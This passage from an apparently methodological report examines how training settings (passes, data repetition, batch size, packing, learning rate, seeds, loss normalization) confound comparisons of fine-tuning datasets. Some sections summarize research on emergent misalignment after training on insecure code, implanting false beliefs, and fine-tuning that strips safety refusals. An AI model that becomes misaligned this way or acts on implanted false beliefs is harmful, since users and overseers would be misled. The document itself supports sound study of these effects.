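The onset also varied between runs. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B it came at step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another. Only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, so at any checkpoint many models would have looked safe.

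In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and was much better aligned. They warn that many claims about which data causes more misalignment overlook training settings such as the learning rate. The safeguard in *BLOCK-EM* worked for one pass over the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

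A short run can also make a dataset look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long mathematics solutions. The model's instruction-following score started at 64.2%, fell after one pass, and reached 68.9% after eight. Scores on several tests outside mathematics also fell and then recovered.

In the same experiment, the model also complied with more harmful requests. Ren and colleagues compared this run with one that used the same problems and final solutions but left out the long reasoning, and safety fell much less in the second run. They attribute the difference to the habits of persistence and exploration that long reasoning teaches. Both runs had the same number of examples, passes and steps, but removing the reasoning also removed many supervised tokens, so the amount of text may explain part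 of the difference.

The number of passes also matters when researchers implant beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trains models to accept false facts, usually through an adapter, a small set of added weights that training changes while the original weights stay fixed. With the smallest possible adapter, belief became strong only after ten passes. A weak result after one pass would have been little evidence about whether the documents could implant the beliefs.

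### Repeating the smaller dataset or cutting the larger one

At a fixed batch size, a researcher can equalize gradient steps by repeating the smaller dataset or shortening the larger one. For datasets A and B, this means making ten passes over B or using only 1,000 conversations from A.

Cutting A to 1,000 conversations keeps the number of passes equal but discards nine tenths of the dataset. If A is valuable because it covers many situations, the cut removes much of that value. Both models get only 16 updates, which may be too few to show either dataset's effect. The result can also depend on which conversations remain, so the researcher needs several random draws.

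Repeating B keeps all the data and gives both models 156 updates. But the model trained on B then trains on each transcript ten times, while the other trains on each conversation once. If B does better, its transcripts may be more useful, or the repetition may have helped. The repeated run also covers ten times as many supervised tokens.

A researcher choosing between repeating and cutting data needs to know how much repetition changes the result when the data source stays the same.

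### Training on fewer examples for more passes

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested this with long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). They took examples from the training data of the open model Olmo 3, covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation. They removed examples longer than 10,000 tokens, then drew nine random subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the examples in the next smaller one.

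They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates was the number of examples times the number of passes. With a budget of 51,200 updates, they could train once on 51,200 examples, twice on 25,600, and so on, up to 256 times on 200. Each run started from the same pretrained model and had its own complete learning-rate schedule. Because every subset came from the same pool, runs with equal updates also had roughly equal total tokens. The main difference between them was how many distinct examples the model saw.

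The three tests were the GPQA set of graduate-level science questions and two years of the AIME mathematics competition. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests after 51,200 updates. It also gives token accuracy, the share of response tokens in a sample of the training data that matched the model's top prediction.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B: test accuracy (%) | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: test accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: token accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: test accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy (%) |
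|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 78.8 | 18.9 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 84.2 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 91.6 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 97.7 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
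| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. Its accuracy stopped improving at about the point where it had memorized the training data. Both Qwen models peaked earlier and then declined, and the smaller one's score fell to less than half of its peak. Kopiczko and colleagues propose using token accuracy to decide when to stop repeating the data.

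Repetition produced some of the usual signs of overfitting. Loss on held-out examples rose with the number of passes, even as test accuracy improved. But on the general-knowledge test MMLU, repeating 200 examples caused less forgetting than training once on a larger set for the same number of updates.

More data still helped when the number of passes stayed the same. In another experiment, Olmo3-7B trained for 16 passes on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. Its average accuracy was 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600, although training on the larger set also took four times as many updates.

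### What the repeated runs learned

Much of the improvement came from finishing more answers, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. On average across the tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass and about 89% after 32 passes. An appendix separates this effect from the rest of the improvement for GPQA, though the overall accuracies there are somewhat higher than those in the main results.

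| Passes | Examples | Answers finished (%) | Correct among finished (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.6 | 40.0 |

Overall accuracy is the share of answers finished times the accuracy among finished answers. From 1 to 16 passes, the share finished more than tripled while accuracy among finished answers fell slightly, so the whole gain came from finishing more answers. The one-pass model may have finished mainly on easier questions, in which case the similar accuracy would hide some improvement in reasoning. The 16-pass model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, which is 39% of the additional answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Repetition therefore produced many useful answers, but the gain in overall accuracy is weak evidence that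 it taught the model to reason better.

Why repetition helps a model finish its responses is still an open problem, according to Kopiczko and colleagues. A single pass over 51,200 examples contains as many response endings as 128 passes over 400, so both give the model equal practice at stopping.

The learning rate is a less serious concern. It was chosen for each model by testing several values on the one-pass run with 51,200 examples, then used for every other run. This should have favoured the one-pass run, which still lost. But it could have affected which number of passes did best, because a lower rate might have reduced the Qwen models' decline.

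The result is harder to apply to alignment data. In another test, Kopiczko and colleagues split the Qwen3-8B solutions by whether the final answer was right. After 16 passes, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA when trained on wrong answers and 23.4% when trained on right ones, with smaller differences on AIME. The wrong answers may have come from harder problems. On these tests, learning the form of a long solution seems to matter more than whether the solution is correct, but a dataset for honesty is meant to teach the content of its responses.

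Unfinished replies count as failures on GPQA, but a test for harmful replies may count them as safe and so overstate the model's safety. Researchers who compare runs with different numbers of passes should therefore report how often each model finishes its replies.

### When repetition helps less

Ren and colleagues tested repetition at a larger batch size. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same kind of mathematics data in three runs of 640 updates each.

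| | 20,480 examples, 8 passes, batch of 256 | About 2,500 examples, 8 passes, batch of 32 | 20,480 examples, 1 pass, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 66.0 | 61.7 | 48.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.1 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 63.3 | 59.9 | 46.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68.9 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 72.8 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

With a batch of 32, repeating the small set beat one pass over the large set on the first four tests, which supports the result from Kopiczko and colleagues. But the one-pass run did best on HaluEval, the test in the table closest to an alignment goal. Eight passes over the large set did better than eight passes over the small one, so distinct examples still had value. Those two runs match on steps and passes, but the large-set run used a larger batch, so the model saw eight times as many examples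 in total.

The format of the responses can determine whether repetition helps. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of arithmetic, either once on 384,000 examples or 64 times on 6,000. Repeating the 6,000 examples worked better than using them once when the solutions combined several operations in one written step, but it lowered the score when the solutions left operations out. At equal computation, fresh examples helped both shortened formats more than they helped fully written-out solutions.

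O'Neill and colleagues found a much lower limit with their business datasets. After about two passes, loss on held-out examples began to rise. Further training did not improve the judged quality of the output, and it weakened the model's ability to follow general instructions. Adding examples lowered the loss but did not raise the useful limit much beyond two passes. By contrast, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning data could be repeated 64 times before its models overfit, so no single number of passes is safe for every dataset and model.

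*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses repetition theoretically in linear regression, a much simpler problem than training a language model. It estimates how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match *K* passes over *N* examples. When *K* is small, the factor is about *K*, so a repeated pass helps about as much as a pass over fresh data. As *K* grows, the benefit levels off, at a point that rises with *N*. The theory concerns loss on new data. In the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, that loss got worse with repetition while test accuracy improved, so the theory does not explain their gains in accuracy.

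### Comparing a small curated set with a large one

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 carefully chosen conversations with 50,000 ordinary ones, training for one pass over each set with 64 conversations per batch. Training takes 16 steps on the small set and 782 on the large one. The small set might win despite far fewer updates, but if it loses, the model may have had too little training to learn from it.

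Giving the small set 50 passes equalizes the steps, but gains from repetition can then be mistaken for better data. In the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, 400 randomly chosen examples beat 51,200. If an expert had chosen those 400, the result would have looked like proof of good curation.

Projects that publish small datasets often train on them for many passes. Kopiczko and colleagues note that training on LIMO, a curated reasoning set, took 15 passes, while Olmo 3 was trained with two passes over more than 2 million examples. Comparing models from such projects mixes the effect of curation with the effect of repetition.

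A random subset of the large dataset provides a better control. The researcher trains one model on the 1,000 curated conversations and another on 1,000 random ones, with the same batch size and number of passes. If the conversations are similar in length, any difference between the models comes mainly from how the conversations were selected. A third run on all 50,000 conversations can show whether the small set is good enough to replace the large one. Testing each model after several numbers of passes would also show whether the ranking depends on when training stops.

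### Batch size and packing

The table extends the earlier example of one pass over datasets A and B to more ways of forming batches.

| Contents of each batch | Dataset | Steps | Conversations per step | Supervised tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 conversations | A | 156 | 64 | 38,400 |
| | B | 16 | 64 | 384,000 |
| 64,000 processed tokens, packed | A | 156 | 64 | 38,400 |
| | B | 625 | 1.6 | 9,600 |
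| 1 million processed tokens, packed | A | 10 | 1,000 | 600,000 |
| | B | 40 | 25 | 150,000 |
| 38,400 supervised tokens | A | 156 | 64 | 38,400 |
| | B | 156 | 6.4 | 38,400 |

With packing, B takes four times as many steps as A at either batch size. Filling each batch to a fixed number of supervised tokens equalizes the steps without repeating data, as batches of about six transcripts did in the earlier example.

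The figure of 625 steps is right only if the trainer can cut a transcript in two. Wang and colleagues describe random packing, which joins all the conversations and cuts the result at the maximum length, so it can separate a response from its instruction. They also describe greedy packing, which fits whole conversations together. A 64,000-token sequence has room for only one whole 40,000-token transcript, so greedy packing with one sequence per batch would take 1,000 steps over B and leave more than a third of each sequence empty.

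Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for four passes over 69,000 chat conversations, which took 1,964 steps without packing, 728 with random packing and 492 with greedy packing. Greedy packing cut the number of steps by a factor of 4.0 for this dataset and 6.5 for a mixture of 1.2 million conversations. Two datasets that take the same number of steps without packing can therefore take different numbers with it.

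Fewer steps did not hurt in these experiments. With greedy packing, average scores on the chat data rose from 49.6 to 50.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 61.5 to 65.9 for the 70-billion-parameter one. *LIONs* (2024) also got its best SFT results by combining packing with masking the user's text. In Hugging Face's experiment, described earlier, packing gave worse results on some tests. The results may differ because several hundred updates were enough for the chat data, while packing a smaller dataset may leave too few. Packing can also affect how much weight each token gets in the loss, which a later section explains.

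Small batches are a reasonable way to give a small dataset more updates. Marek and colleagues found that batches as small as one example matched or beat larger ones when they tuned the optimizer. Most of their evidence comes from pretraining, but a batch of one also worked when they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One setting needs to change with the batch. Adam's average of squared gradients, v_t, keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each step, and Marek and colleagues adjust that fraction when the batch size changes from *B* to *B\**:

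$$\beta_2^{*} = \beta_2^{\,B^{*}/B}$$

Raising Adam's β₂ when the batch shrinks keeps its running average of squared gradients spread over the same number of tokens. If a researcher cuts the batch for dataset B to a tenth of its size, a β₂ of 0.95 should become about 0.995. Marek and colleagues reran an earlier study that had favoured large batches and found that small batches had done worse largely because β₂ was left unchanged.

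Batch size may also matter apart from the number of steps. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), which compares methods of training adapters, mainly holds the number of examples fixed, so larger batches take fewer steps. It also reports tests with equal steps, in which batch size still had a large effect, although the larger batches then trained on more examples. O'Neill and colleagues found a small effect. They varied batch size from 8 to 64 examples, which reduced the number of steps from 625 to 78, but batch size explained no more than 7% of the variation in final loss, while the choice of dataset explained at least 56%.

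Some researchers increase the batch size with the dataset, which partly evens out the number of gradient steps. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses batches of 8 for fewer than 200 examples and 128 for 5,000 to 20,000. One pass then takes 20 steps for 160 examples and 125 for 16,000, so 100 times the data gives only about six times as many steps. The learning rate also rises nearly fourfold, from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so even runs with equal steps could move the weights by different amounts.

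## Using the same training settings or tuning them for each dataset

Every run also needs a learning rate, a batch size and a schedule that raises and lowers the learning rate during training. Most researchers choose these settings once and use them for every dataset. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, for example, uses a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 128 and two passes over the data for every selected subset, closely following an earlier study.

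The argument for using the same settings for every dataset is that only the data then differs. This also takes less compute, because each dataset needs only one configuration, and it stops a researcher from adjusting the settings until a preferred dataset gives the best results.

The argument against identical settings is that they can suit one dataset and not the other, so the dataset that does worse may only have had the wrong learning rate. Identical settings can also produce different training when the datasets differ in size. The schedule in *A Critical Look* raises the learning rate gradually over the first 3% of steps. In one pass at 64 conversations per batch, this increase lasts about five steps for dataset A and less than one for dataset B.

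### Fixed and tuned performance

Let q(D, λ) be the score of a model trained on dataset D with settings λ. An experiment with identical settings λ₀ estimates

$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = q(A, \lambda_0) - q(B, \lambda_0)$$

while an experiment that tunes the settings separately for each dataset estimates

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = \max_{\lambda} q(A, \lambda) - \max_{\lambda} q(B, \lambda)$$

The difference between two datasets under the same training settings (the fixed difference) can vary in size and even in sign from the difference when settings are tuned for each dataset (the tuned difference). The fixed difference matters to a developer who will add the new data to an existing recipe without changing the settings, for example when the data will be a small share of a large mixture, while the tuned difference matters to a developer who will design a training run for the better dataset.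 Papers often call one dataset "better" without saying which difference is meant, and most of them measure the fixed difference.

### A ranking that depends on the learning rate

The most thorough evidence comes from pretraining. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how AI companies commonly divide the work. A data team trains a small model, called a proxy, on each candidate dataset, using the same settings each time. It then passes the best-performing dataset to another team, which tunes the settings for a much larger model. So the data team measures the fixed difference on a small model, but the company needs to know the tuned difference on a large one.

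Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a version that had stricter limits on repeated phrases. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each version at two similar learning rates, both close to the best value, and repeated each run with three random seeds. At the lower rate, the original DCLM gave a lower loss on held-out text and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks, but at the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures. Wang and colleagues suspect that smaller learning rates work better for text with more repetition.

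They found a similar problem with six mixtures of web pages, which differed in the share of pages that resembled Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, the mixture with 70% of such pages looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's. At learning rates below 10⁻³, the six mixtures ranked in the correct order.

### How curvature can reverse a ranking

A single training step shows how this can happen. Let θ be the model's weights, η the learning rate and g the gradient of the training loss on a dataset. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg. (Adam also rescales the gradient, which this derivation ignores.) A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the validation loss after a small change δ in the weights:

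$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta) + \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the validation loss curves. Substituting δ = −ηg gives the change in validation loss:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2} b, \qquad a = \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta) \cdot g, \qquad b = g^{T} H g$$

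The number *a* measures how well the step points in the direction that lowers the validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. If *b* is large, a long step can overshoot. Because *a* is multiplied by η and *b* by η², curvature matters little at a small learning rate but more at a large one.

Dataset 1 lowers the loss more than dataset 2 when

$$a_1 - a_2 > \frac{\eta}{2}\,(b_1 - b_2)$$

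If dataset 1 has both the better direction and the higher curvature, the ranking reverses at η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂). For example, if a₁ = 1.0, b₁ = 30, a₂ = 0.9 and b₂ = 10, the ranking reverses at η = 0.01. At η = 0.005, dataset 1 lowers the loss by 0.0046 and dataset 2 by 0.0044. At η = 0.02, dataset 1 lowers it by 0.014 and dataset 2 by 0.016.

Real training uses batches, which add noise to the gradient. If Σ is the covariance of the gradient across examples and B the number of examples per batch, this noise adds, on average, the following amount to the change in validation loss:

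$$\frac{\eta^2\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{2B}$$

A high learning rate tends to do more harm when a dataset's examples are very varied, especially with small batches. This could affect dataset B when a researcher shrinks its batches to about six transcripts to match dataset A's number of training steps.

### Comparing datasets at a very small learning rate

Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the direction term dominates. They tested this on 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of subjects, three published corpora, six quality filters and four levels of filtering for repetition. The models ranged from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. For each recipe, they tuned the large model over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They checked whether the recipes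 ranked in the same order on the proxy models as on the tuned large model.

At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. It exceeded 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter model, trained at 10⁻⁵, and a tuned model with 1 billion parameters. Rankings also varied less between random seeds at small rates. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less. At small learning rates, the correlation stayed above 0.90 across the tested values of both.

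The one-step expansion explains why rankings can reverse, but it does not show that the smallest learning rate ranks datasets correctly. With the best learning rate for each dataset, η = a/b, the loss falls by a²/(2b), which still depends on curvature. In the example above, dataset 1 reduces the loss more at a tiny learning rate, but after tuning, dataset 2 reduces it by 0.041 and dataset 1 by 0.017. The evidence for the remedy therefore comes from the experiments and from a proof for random-feature models, which are much simpler networks.

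All of this evidence comes from pretraining, with models trained from scratch in a single pass over the data. Wang and colleagues scored them mostly by loss, with some multiple-choice tests. SFT starts from a capable model, often repeats the data, and aims to change behaviour. Its usual learning rates, around 10⁻⁵, fall within the range that Wang and colleagues call tiny, but what counts as tiny depends on the curvature of the particular model.

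The general warning probably applies to alignment training too, since nothing in the expansion is specific to pretraining, but the remedy is more doubtful. Loss is continuous and registers very small changes in a model, whereas a refusal rate may not move until the weights have changed a good deal. At a tiny learning rate, two alignment datasets could therefore look equally harmless or equally useless. A researcher could instead measure the probability that the model assigns to a good response, but would need to check that it tracks the model's behaviour.

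### One setting for more than 1,000 models

Harada and colleagues tuned their training settings in a pilot and then held them fixed across datasets. In the pilot, they trained Llama3-8B on six datasets of about 1,000 examples each, trying 96 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and training method on each dataset. This produced 5,760 models, counting a checkpoint after each of ten passes through the data. They then chose one setting for training all the weights (a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32) and another for adapters (2 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 128), and used these for ten datasets and 12 base models.

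Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was the best predictor of a dataset's value. Datasets with lower perplexity for the base model generally led to larger gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the test barely predicted the gains (correlation 0.11). A dataset's effect also depended on the model, and two datasets that worked well together for one model could conflict for another. Models trained on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over those trained on 1,000. Training all the weights gave better results on difficult mathematics, while adapters had a small advantage on open-ended questions.

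These results describe performance at settings chosen on one base model. The link with perplexity may arise partly because the chosen learning rate suited familiar text better than unfamiliar text. In the web-page mixtures of Wang and colleagues, the best learning rate changed with the share of pages that a simple Wikipedia model predicted well. Most of the 12 benchmarks that Harada and colleagues used measure knowledge, mathematics or programming. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the closest to an alignment goal.

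### Safety depends on settings as well as data

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this damage comes from the training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on several datasets and measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts to which the model gave no recognisable refusal. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and how many batches they combined into each update.

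| Training data | Attack success with standard fine-tuning (%) | Attack success after tuning the settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (general instructions) | 15.96 | 4.62 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 18.46 | 8.08 |
| AOA (ten examples of total obedience) | 45.77 | 0.0 |

AOA ranks as the most harmful dataset under fixed settings but the least harmful under tuned ones. However, the tuned run may have barely taught the model to obey. The model scored 3.03 out of 10 on a general helpfulness test both before and after tuning, which doesn't settle whether it learned to obey. When a researcher tunes for safety alone, the best learning rate is often zero, so the tuning must also require that the model learns what the data teaches.

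Tuning on Dolly also lowered the Llama model's score on complicated but harmless prompts from 80.48 to 74.76. *DataRx* (2026) reports a similar tension in fine-tuning for particular tasks. Higher learning rates generally improved task accuracy, but one model lost much of its safety even at the conservative rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to how far training moves the weights. Attacks succeeded more often when fine-tuning had moved the weights further. When they added random noise to the weights instead of training, safety disappeared while general performance declined only slowly. A dataset can therefore look unsafe because the training settings moved the weights too far.

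The learning rate can also change the apparent size of a difference between datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. At the default learning rate, the gap in alignment was 2.38 points on a ten-point scale. At 3% of that rate, the gap was 0.56 points, although the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

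A dataset's content still matters when the training settings are the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca with identical settings. They also trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This caused much less harm than training on the original answers, so new content seems to do more damage than the fine-tuning process itself.

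Some rankings also stay the same when the learning rate changes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divided Dolly into five subsets by predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each. Attack success fell steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest at every learning rate tested, although at 10⁻⁵ even the riskiest reached only 13.9%. The paper recalculated the risk scores at each rate, so the subsets may have differed between rates. It also chose the subsets to differ in risk, and a ranking of two similar datasets may be less stable.

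### How many runs a small difference needs

Two runs with the same data and settings can still produce different models, because the random seed affects things like the order of the examples. When Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of a Llama model on Dolly for four passes, the share of harmful requests they fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. This was their most extreme case, and some of the variation comes from randomness in how the models generate answers. For three of their 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment with only one of two seeds.

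If σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs and Δ the true difference between two datasets, the number of runs needed for each dataset is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The two *z* values depend on the rates of false alarms and missed differences the researcher will accept. At the usual 5% significance level, the first is 1.96. The second is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 1.28 for a 90% chance. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

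*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives this calculation for reinforcement learning, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives one for SFT on reasoning in Greek.

| Source | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Chance of detection | Difference to detect (points) | Runs per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | 5 | 80% | 5 | 16 |
| *What Broke & Why* | 5 | 80% | 3 | 44 |
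| *What Broke & Why* | 5 | 80% | 2 | 99 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 4.4 | 90% | 6.3 | 11 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 4.4 | 90% | 3.2 | 40 |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, two equally good datasets with one run each would differ by more than 5 points almost half the time. The Greek project trained one configuration with three seeds and had to withdraw five conclusions its researchers had written down. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

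Behaviour may vary less than accuracy. In the Greek project, all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and their average reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses one fine-tuned model per setting. The paper repeats one setting with resampled data and finds little variation, but it tests only one model this way and does not isolate the effect of the seed. Researchers therefore need to estimate σ for the behaviour they are measuring.

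Evaluating more responses reduces sampling noise, but it cannot replace more training runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when nine finished models were each tested 20 times on small mathematics tests, without any retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that classifying prompts as safe or unsafe from a single response gets 7.6% of them wrong. When Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules for emergent misalignment, the largest difference in scores shrank as they evaluated more responses, so part of the apparent effect was sampling noise.

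### Tuning only the favoured dataset

Researchers who propose a new dataset often put more effort into tuning the training settings for it than for the datasets they compare it with. Kim and colleagues' results show how much this could matter. The table gives the difference in attack success between Dolly and Alpaca for each combination of standard and tuned settings.

| | Dolly, standard | Dolly, tuned |
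|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, standard | Dolly safer by 2.5 points | Dolly safer by 13.8 points |
| Alpaca, tuned | Alpaca safer by 7.9 points | Dolly safer by 3.5 points |

Dolly is slightly safer than Alpaca when both datasets get the same treatment. Tuning only Dolly makes its advantage about four times as large as it is when both are tuned, and tuning only Alpaca makes Alpaca the safer dataset.

Unequal tuning causes bias even when the settings have no effect. Suppose a researcher tries six equally good learning rates on the favoured dataset, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The best run will score about 5.6 points above the average by luck. If the rival dataset gets only one run, it will appear about 5.6 points worse, a gap nearly as large as the biggest effect in the Greek project.

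Giving each dataset the same number of trials removes most of this bias if the scores are about equally noisy. Wang and colleagues used the same tuning budget for every recipe. After tuning, the researcher should retrain at the chosen settings with new seeds, because the winning score from the search is too high for both datasets. The range of settings searched also has to suit both datasets. If the best learning rate found for one dataset is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it.

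Fixed settings can hide the same bias if they were originally tuned on one of the datasets. It is safer to tune them for the competing option, as Kopiczko and colleagues did in their repetition experiment. They took the learning rate from the one-pass run, which still lost to repetition. Poor baseline settings instead favor the method being compared with the baseline. A later section describes weak SFT baselines in research on mixed-policy training, which combines SFT with reinforcement learning.

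## Averaging the loss per token or per conversation

A trainer combines the losses on all the supervised tokens in a batch into one number before computing the gradient. It can average over the tokens directly, or average within each conversation first and then across conversations. The choice determines how much a long conversation counts compared with a short one. Researchers often use their training library's default, so two of them can train on the same file at the same learning rate and still give very different weight to the same reply.

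### Four ways to combine the losses

Suppose a batch holds *B* conversations, and conversation *c* has *n_c* supervised tokens. Let ℓ_{c,t} be the loss on its token *t*. Per-token normalization adds up all the losses and divides by the number of supervised tokens in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t}}{\sum_{c=1}^{B} n_c}$$

Per-sequence normalization takes the mean loss of each conversation and then the mean of those means:

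$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{c=1}^{B}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t}$$

A trainer can also skip the division and use the plain sum, or divide the sum by a constant *C* that stays the same for every batch, such as the number of supervised tokens expected in a typical one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{c=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{const}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t}$$

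The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of the gradients, so the factor multiplying a token's loss is also the token's weight in the update. A conversation's weight is the sum of its tokens' weights.

| Normalization | Weight of one token | Weight of one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 1 / (supervised tokens in the batch) | *n_c* / (supervised tokens in the batch) |
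| Per sequence | 1 / (*B* × *n_c*) | 1 / *B* |
| Sum | 1 | *n_c* |
| Fixed constant | 1 / *C* | *n_c* / *C* |

Per-token normalization divides the summed loss by the number of supervised tokens in each batch, so it weights tokens equally only within a batch. If one batch contains 20,000 supervised tokens and the next contains 80,000, a token in the smaller batch has four times the weight. Only summing the loss or dividing that sum by a fixed constant gives every token in the dataset the same weight.

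The effect is largest in small batches. With one conversation per batch, averaging per token and averaging per conversation give the same loss. Kopiczko and colleagues used a batch size of one in their repetition experiment, so any mean loss would have given every example equal weight, whatever its length.

Packing causes a similar problem for per-sequence normalization, because the number of conversations in a packed batch varies. A conversation weighs more in a batch with a few long transcripts than in one with hundreds of short chats.

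### A batch worked by hand

A batch might contain two conversations. In the first, the assistant admits in 4 tokens that it does not know the answer. The losses on those tokens are 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 4.0 and average 1.0. In the second, the assistant explains something in 16 tokens, whose losses add up to 8.0 and average 0.5.

Per-token normalization gives (4.0 + 8.0) / 20 = 0.60, and per-sequence normalization gives (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Dividing the summed loss of 12.0 by a constant of 100 gives 0.12.

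| Normalization | Loss | Weight of the short reply | Weight of the long reply | Weight of a token in the short reply | Weight of a token in the long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Per sequence | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Sum | 12.0 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant of 100 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

All four losses are computed for the same model on the same data, so a lower number on a training curve may only reflect a different formula. The sum, the constant and the per-token mean all weight the long reply four times as heavily as the short one, and only per-sequence normalization changes that ratio.

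If both replies had the same length, the two means would agree. In a whole dataset, the choice between them matters when lengths vary within the training set. If every conversation in dataset A had exactly 600 supervised tokens, every conversation in dataset B had exactly 6,000, and the researcher trained a separate model on each, switching means would change nothing.

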